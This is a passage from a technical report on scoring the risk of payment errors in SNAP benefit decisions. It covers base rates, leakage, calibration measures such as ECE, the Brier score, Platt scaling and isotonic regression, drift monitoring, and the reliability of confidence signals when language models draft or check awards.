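If m is 100, the office starts with 100 imaginary cases, of which eight are wrong. Adding the 10 real cases, of which three are wrong, gives (3 + 8) ÷ (10 + 100), or 10 percent. The case with the failed wage check now has a risk of 47 percent. If the office had found 300 errors in 1,000 reviewed cases, the same formula would give 28 percent, because the real cases would far outnumber the imaginary ones.

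The right value of m depends on how much the offices' true rates differ. A value of 100 fits a state where those rates have a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points around a mean of 8 percent. If the large offices, whose rates are well measured, range from 2 to 20 percent, m should be smaller. The drawback of smoothing is that an office performing badly will look better than it is until enough of its cases have been reviewed.

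An office's error rate can also reflect the same errors that the checks detect. If the office makes many errors because its staff mistype wages, a failed wage check already captures part of the problem, and multiplying by both would count that part twice. The developer can avoid this by putting the smoothed rate into the regression along with the checks.

Worker experience is also difficult to use as a predictor. Many Wisconsin agencies review every case from a new worker until at least 85 percent of that worker's cases are free of error. At the workshop, one state reported that experience was among its best predictors, with more experienced workers making fewer errors. Another found that experience did not predict errors, but that state gives junior staff simpler cases. When cases are assigned this way, a model without a measure of case difficulty can underestimate how prone new workers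 are to error.

Error rates from before a rule change may be misleading even when the sample is large. In 2022 SNAP began to count the whole benefit as an overpayment in cases with certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and received the right amount. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* reports that this contributed to higher error rates that year. An agency that used rates from 2019 as its starting odds would be predicting errors under the old definition. The definition may change again. Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection* describes a proposal in Congress to remove the tolerance for small errors.

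The rules for selecting cases can go out of date too. Utah told Thorn and colleagues that the cases its tool treated as error-prone turned out to be less error-prone than others. Kansas staff said in 2025 that the errors they were seeing no longer matched criteria the state had updated only three years earlier.

### The Better Government Lab's open model

The open-source SNAP model from the Better Government Lab, a research group at Georgetown University and the University of Michigan, is a practical example of how to combine these elements. Eric Giannella wrote the original code. Chohlas-Wood adapted it, trained the model on public QC records from fiscal 2022 and 2023, and used it to score cases from fiscal 2024.

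The model uses boosted trees to predict whether the benefit was wrong by more than the tolerance. Its inputs are household size, income, deductions, shelter costs, the benefit as a share of the maximum for that household size, and the time since the state last certified the household.

Separate models cover households of one, of two or three, and of four or more, so the same feature can matter more in one group than in another. An error above the tolerance is also easier to make in a large household, because its benefit is larger and the tolerance is the same for everyone. Participants at the workshop pointed out that an error of $58, the tolerance in fiscal 2026, is much larger relative to the benefit of a household of one or two. The disadvantage of separate models is that each has fewer errors to learn from.

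The version that Chohlas-Wood used pools records from 48 states and the District of Columbia and scores cases the same way everywhere, so each state benefits from many more examples than its own auditors could supply. But if one state's computer system has an unusual fault, a model trained mostly on other states' cases is unlikely to detect it. Pooling is like smoothing with a very large m, in that it treats the same kind of case as equally risky in every state.

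In the typical state with an error rate of at least 6 percent in the public records, the model scores a randomly chosen wrong decision higher than a randomly chosen correct one about 77 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. The score is useful, but it still ranks many correct decisions above wrong ones. Some households also get no score. Chohlas-Wood had to leave 9.5 percent of the households in the public records out of the simulated reviews because they had special benefit calculations or incomplete or inconsistent records. A state using such a model would need another way to choose which of those cases to review.

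Chohlas-Wood also tested how much better information would help, by adding an invented signal U to the score. Its values were centred on zero for correct decisions and on d for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Bayes' rule then gives

new log odds = old log odds + dU − d²/2

If d is 1 and a case has a signal of 2, the last two terms add 1.5 to its log odds, which multiplies its odds by about 4.5 and raises a score of 10 percent to 33 percent. Given one wrong decision and one correct one, the model would score the wrong one higher 85 percent of the time with d at 1, and 95 percent of the time with d at 2. But the formula assumes that the signal is independent of the existing score among wrong decisions and among correct ones. A real new data source, such as a better wage database, would probably overlap with what the model already uses and help less.

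### Which features matter

The lab also analyzed QC records from 2017 to 2023 to see which features best predict errors, as reported in Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026). Adding the benefit as a share of the maximum made the predictions significantly more accurate. Households with lower benefits tended to have errors too small to count, while households at or near the maximum had more errors above the tolerance. One likely reason is that the state has counted little income after deductions for households near the maximum, so if it missed a job, the correct benefit may be much lower.

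The ratio of shelter costs to gross income was another useful feature because it is a partial proxy for information missing from the file. A household that reports $1,000 in rent and $700 in income must be getting the difference from somewhere, possibly unreported wages.

The finding on self-employment is more surprising, since two-thirds of the states with tools treat self-employment as a warning sign. Small errors were common among the self-employed, but errors above the tolerance were less common than in households with ordinary jobs. Rhode Island's tool, which holds any case with self-employment income, may be sending reviewers many errors that don't affect the state's official error rate. The lab still wanted to confirm the result with states' full records, because self-employed people might be more common among the ineligible households that the public data omit.

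State analysts at the workshop named many of the same features. They had also found that simple summaries, such as the number of income sources or types of deduction, often predicted better than the raw figures alone. One state looks for round amounts, such as a mortgage payment of exactly $1,000, which may be a guess. To predict workers' mistakes, participants suggested counting the screens a worker must go through to process a case. Many modelled these mistakes separately from households' errors, since an agency would respond differently to each. These reports come from practitioners, without published tests, so they are more useful as a list of features to try than as evidence that any one of them works.

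### Leakage from the review

A model can do very well in testing and then fail in use if its training data contain facts that nobody knew at the time of the decision. This is called *leakage*, and it can happen in many ways with QC records.

The family of four in the earlier example reported $1,400 in wages but earned $1,900. The state calculated the benefit from $1,400 and paid $120 too much. The auditor then discovered the true wages, so the QC record may show $1,900 in wages next to a benefit based on $1,400. A model trained on such records can learn the almost perfect rule that a decision was wrong if the benefit doesn't fit the wages.

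The rule does not help with a new application. The eligibility system has only the $1,400 figure and has just calculated the benefit from it, so the two are consistent. The model would give the award a low score because nobody has found the mistake yet.

The lab's code is meant to undo the auditors' corrections and reconstruct the information the eligibility worker had at the time. Chohlas-Wood relied on this reconstruction, which is only approximate, so some leakage could remain. A state can do better by saving a copy of each case when the decision is made and training only on those copies.

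Other leaks are easier to overlook. A developer might match January's awards with wage reports that didn't arrive until April, or include case notes that an auditor added months later. An office's past error rate can also leak part of the answer if it includes the case being predicted. If the office has 10 reviewed cases, a single error moves the rate by 10 percentage points. The developer should calculate the rate from earlier cases only.

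Using a score changes the records that later versions are trained on. If a supervisor corrects a high-risk award before payment, QC auditors will later find nothing wrong with it. A model retrained on such records would rate similar awards as safe and stop flagging them. Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues recommend storing the identity and original benefit amount of every flagged case, so that analysts can tell which awards were right from the start and which ones someone corrected.

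### The chance of an error and its size

A 41 percent chance of error could refer to a $20 mistake or a $400 one. The developer has to decide which errors the model should predict, based on what the agency wants to prevent.

In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues advise states that want to lower their payment error rate to train their models on errors above the tolerance. In their example, a worker forgets the annual cost-of-living increase in a household's Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Correcting this would change the SNAP benefit by only $10 to $20, too little to count toward the error rate.

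Most of the workshop's participants also predicted errors above the tolerance, but some included smaller ones because they help reveal trends and give the model more to learn from. Small errors can also add up. A household underpaid by $45 a month loses $540 a year, and a model trained only on larger errors would not have learned to flag it.

An agency that wants to estimate errors in dollars can build two models. One uses all cases to estimate the chance of an error, and the other uses only the wrong decisions to estimate the error's size. Multiplying the two estimates gives the expected error in dollars.

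The size of an error should be a positive amount whether the household got too much or too little. Suppose a case has a 10 percent chance of a $100 overpayment and a 10 percent chance of a $100 underpayment. If overpayments count as positive and underpayments as negative, they cancel out and the expected error is zero. If they are added together, as in the payment error rate, the expected error is $20. The size model will usually be the weaker of the two, because it is trained only on wrong decisions and a few very large errors can distort it.

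Connecticut is testing a score that also includes the chance that a review would fix the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (Lollo and Wallace, 2026) describes a randomized trial with two boosted-tree models. One predicts whether a case has a payment error, and the other predicts whether the state's current review process can fix it. The researchers combine the two predictions into one score and send the 60 highest-scoring cases to reviewers each week.

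Predicting whether a reviewer would correct an error, as well as whether there is one, can change which case comes first. Suppose one award has a 30 percent chance of an error, most likely from an undisclosed cash job, and a reviewer would find and fix such an error 20 percent of the time. Another has a 15 percent chance of an error, most likely a mistyped rent, which a reviewer would fix 80 percent of the time. The first award is twice as likely to be wrong, but reviewing it has a 6 percent chance of correcting an error, compared with 12 percent for the second.

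## How is a score calibrated and tested?

An agency can check a score of 30 percent only by reviewing decisions with that score and counting the errors. The test cases should come from random audits. They must also be new to the model, because a model can fit the cases it was trained on far better than others. The most realistic test uses decisions made after the training cases, such as the fiscal 2024 cases that Chohlas-Wood used to test the SNAP model.

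Formally, a score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(decision is wrong | score = s) = s

The left side is the share of wrong decisions among those that score s. A single decision can't confirm or refute a score of 30 percent, since it is either wrong or correct. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that the idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, and reproduces a table from 1920. In that table, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49 percent chance of rain, so those forecasts were a little low.

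### Reliability diagrams

Few decisions have exactly the same score, so analysts group them into bands. Suppose an agency audits 1,000 decisions at random and finds 100 errors (the figures are invented):

| Score band | Decisions audited | Average score | Errors found | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 500 | 2% | 15 | 3% |
| 5% to 10% | 200 | 7% | 16 | 8% |
| 10% to 20% | 150 | 14% | 21 | 14% |
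| 20% to 40% | 100 | 29% | 25 | 25% |
| Over 40% | 50 | 55% | 23 | 46% |

A *reliability diagram* plots each row as a point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed error rate on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Here the low scores are slightly too low and the high scores are too high, which is typical of an overconfident score.

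The choice of bands can change how well calibrated a score appears. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bands. An agency should therefore choose its bands before it sees the results. Ten equal-width bands would suit most error-risk scores badly, because nearly all decisions would fall into the first two.

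Each point also needs an error bar. The top band is off by 9 percentage points, but it contains only 50 decisions, so its standard error is 7 points. None of the gaps in this table is large enough to rule out chance by itself.

### Measuring calibration and usefulness

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major measures of calibration. The most familiar is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the score and the observed error rate, weighted by the number of decisions in each band:

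ECE = Σ (decisions in band ÷ all decisions) × |observed rate − average score|

For the table above, the ECE is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.55 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated score would average about 1.5 points on a test of this size, because observed rates vary by chance, so this result does not by itself indicate a fault. To interpret an ECE, the agency needs to know how large it would be by chance alone.

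The *Brier score* doesn't need bands. It is the average squared difference between the score and what happened:

Brier score = average of (s − y)², where y is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was correct

The Brier score measures the average squared difference between each risk score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was correct. A risk score of 30 percent therefore adds 0.49 to the total before averaging if the decision was wrong and 0.09 if it was correct. A lower Brier score is better, and its expected value is lowest when each risk score equals the true chance of an error.

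The next table compares three ways to score the same 1,000 decisions. The first gives every decision the base rate. The second gives each decision its band's average score from the table above. The third ranks the decisions in the same order as the second, but its scores are far too high because the developer trained the model on equal numbers of wrong and correct decisions and never corrected for it.

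| Score | ECE | Brier score | Ranks a wrong decision above a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every decision | 0 points | 0.090 | 50% of the time |
| The score above | 1.55 points | 0.079 | 77% |
| Same order, inflated | 27 points | 0.177 | 77% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise an ECE of zero for the base-rate score, even though that score is useless for choosing which decisions to review. The inflated score would work for a supervisor who only needs to rank decisions by risk, but it would predict about 37 errors per 100 decisions when there are 10. An agency should therefore report both calibration and a measure of how well the score separates wrong decisions from correct ones, such as the AUC in the last column. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, gives the Brier score priority over the ECE for the same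 reason.

Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts, which for the second score are:

0.0791 = 0.0006 (miscalibration) − 0.0115 (discrimination) + 0.0900 (uncertainty)

The uncertainty is the Brier score of the base-rate forecast, and the discrimination is how much a perfectly calibrated version of the risk score would improve on that forecast. Better calibration could improve this agency's risk score very little, so the agency needs better information about its cases. By contrast, one rain forecast for Niamey, from a world-leading weather centre, separated wet days from dry ones better than two of its three rivals, but it was so badly calibrated that its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from giving every day the same probability.

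Brier scores from different states are hard to compare because they depend on how often decisions are wrong. Giving every decision the state's base rate as its risk score yields a Brier score of 0.090 where 10 percent of decisions are wrong and 0.056 where 6 percent are. The improvement over this baseline, here 12 percent, is more informative.

### Platt scaling

If a score ranks decisions well but its probabilities are off, an agency can leave the model alone and convert its output to better probabilities. *Platt scaling* does this with two numbers. In the version that suits scores which are already probabilities, the formula is

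new log odds = A × old log odds + B

B moves all the scores up or down. A pulls them towards 50 percent if it is below 1 and pushes them away from 50 percent if it is above 1. Fitting the formula to the 1,000 audits gives A = 0.81 and B = −0.35. With these values, a score of 55 percent becomes 45 percent and a score of 2 percent becomes 3 percent.

Platt scaling can detect a fault that the ECE misses, because it uses all the audits to estimate only two numbers. The 95 percent confidence interval for A, about 0.64 to 0.97, excludes 1, so this score is probably overconfident, even though that can't be proved from any single band. With 100 audits instead of 1,000, the interval would be about three times as wide, and the agency couldn't tell whether to move the scores closer together or further apart. The agency would then do better to leave A at 1 and estimate only B.

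The original version of Platt scaling uses the raw score instead of its log odds. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this can miscalibrate a score that is already a calibrated probability. The log-odds version can leave such a score unchanged, with A = 1 and B = 0. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) finds a related problem when developers discard many of the correct decisions to balance the training set, which inflates the model's probabilities. The original version improves these probabilities, so it appears to work, but it cannot fully correct them.

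### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the audited decisions by score and looks for places where the error rate falls instead. If one group of 50 decisions has an error rate of 10 percent and the next 50, with higher scores, have a rate of 6 percent, it merges them and gives all 100 a risk of 8 percent. It repeats this until no reversals are left. The result is a step function that can follow almost any rising curve, including some that Platt scaling cannot fit however many audits the agency has.

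The staircase is weak at its ends. All decisions that score below the lowest-scoring error in the audits get a risk of exactly zero, and all that score above the highest-scoring correct decision get 100 percent. If 2 percent of low-scoring decisions are wrong, the first error will typically be about 50 audited decisions up the list, so an agency would declare some of its caseload free of risk on the evidence of about 50 audits.

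*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight prediction problems with between 32 and 8,192 calibration cases. Platt scaling gave better probabilities below about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression fitted chance patterns in small samples. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found the opposite with only tens of labeled images and very rare categories. The 2,000 figure is a guide, since it comes from boosted trees whose distortions had the S shape that Platt scaling assumes. A state with fewer than 1,000 QC reviews a year should probably start with Platt scaling and switch only if isotonic regression has a better Brier score on audits not used to fit either method.

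### Refitting the model

Neither method changes the order of the cases, except that isotonic regression creates ties. If a check has stopped predicting errors, or a new kind of error has appeared, the agency has to refit the model on recent random audits and calculate new weights for all the checks.

Refitting needs far more data than recalibrating. With 200 recent audits and 20 errors, a model with 15 inputs has little more than one error per weight, so a chance cluster of errors in one office could change the score substantially. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well. A benefits agency has even more reason to try recalibration first, because it knows the right answer only for the decisions it audits, whereas hospitals usually learn what happened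 to their patients.

### How many audits does the low-risk band need?

Nobody routinely reviews low-scoring decisions, and there are many of them. If an agency makes 50,000 such decisions with an average score of 2 percent, it should expect 1,000 errors among them. If the true error rate is 4 percent, there are 2,000 errors, and reviewers working through an ordinary queue would find none of the extra 1,000.

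If an agency audits n decisions and finds no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on its true error rate is about 3 ÷ n. With a true error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For an agency that finds no errors in 300 audits, the upper limit is about 1 percent, or 500 errors in 50,000 decisions.

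| Audits of the band | Errors expected at 2% | Standard error | Upper limit if no errors are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 points | 3% |
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 point | 1.5% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.8 points | 1% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.6 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.4 points | 0.3% |

If the true error rate is 2 percent, an agency can expect four errors in 200 audits, and the standard error of its estimate is half the rate. The agency might investigate if it found nine or more errors, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. But if the true rate had doubled to 4 percent, it would miss the change about 60 percent of the time. If it audited 500 decisions and investigated at 17 or more errors, it would catch the doubling nearly 80 percent of the time.

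The upper limit is useful for testing a score, but the agency shouldn't use it as the score. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that cautious upper limits may backfire in later calculations and recommends using everything already known about the risk. The smoothing formula for small offices can include that knowledge. If the score predicted 0.5 percent and the agency gives that prediction the weight of 200 past cases, the prediction counts as 1 error in 200 cases. Another 300 audits without an error lower the estimate to 1 in 500, or 0.2 percent.

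### Why scores drift

A score that passes every test at launch can become wrong later. A new rule can turn correct decisions into errors, as SNAP's 2022 change in the treatment of procedural mistakes did. A new form that asks about second jobs separately could prevent many wage errors, which would make the old scores too high. The caseload can also change. If a factory closes, the state may suddenly have many applicants whose last wages still appear in the employers' data, and most of their failed wage checks will be false alarms.

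An agency's corrections can make an accurate score look too high. Suppose 1,000 draft awards each have a score of 30 percent and 300 are wrong, but supervisors fix 250 of them before payment. QC auditors later find that only 5 percent of the issued benefits are wrong. The score is six times that error rate, even though it exactly matched the error rate in the drafts. The agency should therefore compare the auditor's answer with the original draft.

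Corrections can also cause real drift. If supervisors tell workers about the mistakes they find, workers may make fewer of them, and even the drafts will have fewer errors than the score predicts. An agency that saves only the final benefit can't tell whether workers are making fewer mistakes or supervisors are correcting them before the benefit is saved.

### Adjusting for a new base rate

Sometimes the only thing that has changed is how common errors are. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a correction for models trained on data with the wrong base rate. It multiplies the odds of each score by the new odds of an error divided by the old. If the base rate falls from 10 to 6 percent, a score of 30 percent changes as follows:

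- Odds for the old score: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429
- Change in the base odds: (0.06 ÷ 0.94) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 0.574
- New odds: 0.429 × 0.574 = 0.246
- New score: 0.246 ÷ 1.246 = 20 percent

This is the log-odds version of Platt scaling with A fixed at 1 and B at −0.55, so the agency only has to estimate the new base rate. Even that takes a fair number of audits. If 12 of 200 recent decisions were wrong, the 95 percent interval for the base rate runs from about 3.5 to 10 percent, and the adjusted score could be anywhere from 12 to 30 percent.

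The shortcut assumes that wrong and correct decisions each look the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states this assumption formally: the features of each class keep the same distribution while the shares of the classes change. The assumption holds exactly if a developer trained on equal numbers of wrong and correct decisions, chosen at random from each group, and now wants scores for the real caseload. It nearly holds if better training prevents four in ten errors of every kind. The right score would then be 18 percent instead of the shortcut's 20, because the correct decisions now include cases that would previously have been errors.

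### When the shortcut fails

The assumption fails when a new kind of error appears. Suppose half the caseload is pensioners with a score of 2 percent and half is wage earners with a score of 18 percent, so the base rate is 10 percent. The state then gets better wage data but introduces a complicated new rule on medical costs. The error rate falls to 6 percent among wage earners and rises to 6 percent among pensioners.

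| Household | Old score | Score after the shortcut | True error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Wage earners | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| Average | 10% | 6% | 6% |

The shortcut produces scores that are correct on average but wrong for both groups. It lowers the pensioners' scores even though their risk has tripled. An agency that checked only the total number of errors would think the repair had worked, and would have to audit both groups to notice the problem. Scores can also be too high for one group and too low for another when no rule has changed.

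The shortcut can also fail when there is no new kind of error. Suppose the base rate fell because fewer people with several jobs applied. Those who still apply are as hard to assess as before, so a 30 percent risk score for one of them should stay at 30 percent. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the mix of cases changes but the risk of each case doesn't. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes a similar point about weather forecasting, where the base-rate assumption makes no sense because today's conditions cause tomorrow's rain, not the reverse. In benefits, a household's circumstances often cause the error, so an agency shouldn't adjust its scores just because the overall error rate has changed.

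Both situations have occurred in medical studies. A model for predicting heart complications of Kawasaki disease was miscalibrated between two cities with complication rates of 2.4 and 9.7 percent, and *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports an update that changed only B. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, changing only B corrected the average predicted risk of lung damage after radiotherapy but left the slope wrong, so the researchers also had to change A.

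An agency can tell which situation it is in by making the adjustment and then drawing a new reliability diagram from recent audits. If the points are still further from the diagonal than chance would explain, something besides the base rate has changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) takes this approach with loans, testing whether the data fit one possible explanation of miscalibration, a changed default rate.

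### Monitoring a score in use

An agency can detect some warning signs without an audit. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system that estimates calibration from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk score. A benefits agency that watched its average score could spot a broken wage feed within days, but it would miss a new kind of error in households whose data look the same as before.

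To detect when scores have become miscalibrated, the agency has to compare them with audit results as they arrive. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of the evidence of miscalibration and signals an alarm when the total passes a limit. The chart needs only the scores and the outcomes, so a state that has bought a commercial product could use it without access to the supplier's model.

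Detecting drift can take a long time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tests a monitor designed to limit false alarms however long it runs. When drift began in part of the data and spread, the monitor detected it 96 percent of the time, but after an average delay of 1,919 observations. A state with fewer than 1,000 QC reviews a year would wait about two years. These methods come from medicine, credit and image recognition. Published tests on a benefits agency's score are hard to find, so nobody knows how well the methods would work with audits that arrive months late.

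Recalibrating on a fixed timetable can make calibration worse. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, models updated while the event rate was constant ended up less well calibrated than models left alone, presumably because each update added some noise. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared policies over nine yearly periods. Periodic recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made it fluctuate more. Updating only when drift appeared took one retraining and two recalibrations, cost about 73 percent less than continual retraining, and kept most of the benefit. The clinical comparison that favoured recalibration over refitting found that updating a model was better than never updating it, but that the frequency of recalibration made little difference.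 An agency with few labels therefore has good reason to wait for evidence of a problem before recalibrating.

### A testing schedule

The schedule below assumes a base rate of about 10 percent, with half of all decisions in the lowest band. These numbers are a reasonable starting point, but no regulator has set them.

| When | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Audit 1,000 recent random decisions that the developer hasn't used. Report the reliability diagram, Brier score and AUC. | Don't launch unless the score has a better Brier score than the base rate alone. |
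| Every month | Compare the average score and the mix of cases with those at launch. | Look for a new form, a broken data feed or a different kind of applicant. |
| Every month | Audit 100 random decisions and add them to a CUSUM chart. | After an alarm, do the quarterly test at once. |
| Every quarter | Compare the errors found in 300 audits with the sum of their scores. | If the scores predict 30 errors, investigate fewer than 20 or more than 40. Change B only if the cause affects all kinds of case. |
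| Every year | Use all 1,200 audits to redraw the diagram and estimate A and B. Check the lowest band separately. | Recalibrate if the interval for A excludes 1. Refit if the errors have new causes. |
| After a new rule or form | Audit 300 of the affected decisions as soon as possible. | Send affected cases to reviewers until the results are in. |

The quarterly test would trigger an investigation by chance about once every five years. The yearly test would include about 600 audits of the lowest band, enough to detect a rise from 2 to 4 percent most of the time. A state could take many of the 1,200 audits from its existing QC sample if it has saved every draft award with its original score.

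## What changes when a language model makes or checks the decision?

The scores in the earlier sections are based on figures already entered in a database, but a language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text, can work directly from pay stubs, leases and case notes. An agency could have the model draft the decision or check a worker's draft and point out possible errors. Either way, the agency needs to know how likely the model is to be wrong, and it can look for signs of that in four places.

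| Signal | How the agency gets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | The model may give a similar high figure every time |
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities behind the words and digits the model wrote | They may say more about the wording than about the facts |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | The model may repeat the same mistake |
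| A second model's verdict | Ask another model whether the first is right | Both models may misread the same document |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A supplier that calls its product's confidence scores calibrated should therefore say which signal it tested.

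### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but it is often a poor one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy.

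A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for each token it could write next. These probabilities tend to be less inflated than stated confidence, but they can be far off. Gemma-3-4B, a small model in the same study, answered 16 percent of questions correctly. Its expected calibration error was 78 points for stated confidence and 50 points for token probabilities.

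If a model claims 95 percent confidence in every draft award, recalibration can only replace that figure with the share of drafts that are correct overall. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models often contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. Its proposed method reads that information from inside the model and adjusts the stated confidence to match. An agency that rents a commercial model usually can't use this method.

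### Agreement between answers

Agreement across repeated answers can be more informative than a model's stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the two in five small Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions and mathematics problems. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, but only because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agency would do better to start with agreement and recalibrate it.

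Ghosh and colleagues also found that slightly different prompts produced stated confidence scores that barely correlated. An agency that rewords its instructions to the model may therefore have to recalibrate the score, even though its cases have not changed.

Calibration can also get worse on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a confidence score that combined two signals. The model answered each question repeatedly, and the researchers averaged the stated confidence behind the most common answer. The calibration error was 17.6 points on questions like those in the training data and 30.5 points on others. Extra training reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large. A benefits agency's scores could become less well calibrated in a similar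 way after a rule change.

Studies disagree about which signal is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how researchers compare the signals, even when the answers are the same. Much of the evidence comes from small models answering quiz questions or solving sums. Larger models may do better, but an agency has to test the signals on its own audited decisions to find out.

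### When every answer shares an error

Suppose a model reads pay stubs correctly 80 percent of the time. If its mistakes were independent, asking five times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 20 to about 6 percent. But suppose the misread stubs all come from one payroll company that prints two weeks' pay, and the model reads the figure as a month's pay every time. The error rate would still be 20 percent, and the agency would see all five answers agree on every stub, including the misread ones.

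Agreement across repeated runs measures how stable an answer is. It can reveal a blurred digit that the model reads as a 3 one time and an 8 the next, but not a rule that the model misapplies the same way every time.

An agency does best to treat a second model's verdict as another validation check and estimate its likelihood ratio from audited cases. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong, and the second model flags 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. A draft it approves then has about a 3 percent chance of being wrong. If both models misread the same payroll format, the second might flag only 20 percent of the wrong drafts, and its approval would lower the risk from 10 percent to only about 9 percent. A model from a different supplier may make different mistakes, but the two could still share errors if both follow the same ambiguous policy manual.

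### Confidence in a field and confidence in a decision

Many document-reading tools give a confidence score for each field, such as the employer's name or the gross pay. If a decision depends on ten fields and each is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, or about 90 percent

if the errors are independent. With 20 fields it is 82 percent. To be 99 percent sure of all ten fields, the agency would need each one to be right 99.9 percent of the time.

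Errors often occur together, for example because one page is badly scanned. The share of cases with no error could be anywhere from 90 percent, if no two errors fall in the same case, to 99 percent, if the errors in all ten fields fall in the same cases. The agency can't tell from the field scores alone where in that range the true figure lies, so it has to count how many whole decisions were right.

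Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, defines a document-level score as the probability that every critical fact in the document is correct. A fact includes the number, whose money it is, which period it covers and whether it is a payment or a debt. If a tool reads $900 correctly from a two-week pay stub but records it as a month's pay, the fact is wrong.

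Averaging accuracy across fields would hide such an error. If a tool gets 19 of 20 fields right, its average is 95 percent, even if the wrong one is the household's income. Lonkar therefore proposes a separate maximum error rate for each kind of critical field. The agency would compare that maximum with the upper confidence limit of the measured rate, so that it doesn't take a small test without errors as proof of safety. Pages from the same bank statement shouldn't count as independent tests, because a tool that misreads one may misread them all.

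The paper also lists what an agency should measure when people review the tool's output, including how long reviewers take, how often they accept the tool's errors and how often they change something that was right. Lonkar proposes these measures but claims no experimental results for them. The paper's four documents are invented examples.

A benefits agency would also need to estimate the risk that the whole decision is wrong, since an award can depend on several documents and on rules that none of them contain. The benefit could be wrong even when all the facts are right, while a misread employer's name may not change it. The practical approach is to use the document scores as inputs to a model that predicts that risk.

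### A simulation of AI flags

A language model can also describe the suspected error. A risk score of 41 percent gives a supervisor a reason to review a file but doesn't show her where to look, whereas a language model might flag that the pay stub shows $1,900 and the worker entered $1,400. Chohlas-Wood simulated how much this could save when staff review SNAP awards before payment.

He compared three methods on the fiscal 2024 QC records:

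| | Risk scores alone | AI flags alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers check | The same parts of each case, such as earned income and rent | Only the specific discrepancy in each flag | All the flags, then the usual parts of the cases without flags |
| Order | Highest risk first | Costliest kind of error first | Highest risk first within each stage |
| Time | 10 minutes per part | 5 minutes per flag | As for the other two |
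| Chance of correcting an error | 50% | 80% | As for the other two |

The simulation used no language model. It created its flags from the errors that auditors had already recorded. It gave each error that should be visible in the file an 80 percent chance of a flag, and added enough false flags that 80 percent of all flags were correct.

Reviewers cost $40 an hour, of which the state pays $30 after federal reimbursement. The costs exclude building the system and correcting the errors reviewers find. For the two methods that use risk scores, the results are for whichever choice of parts worked best at each budget, which a state couldn't know in advance.

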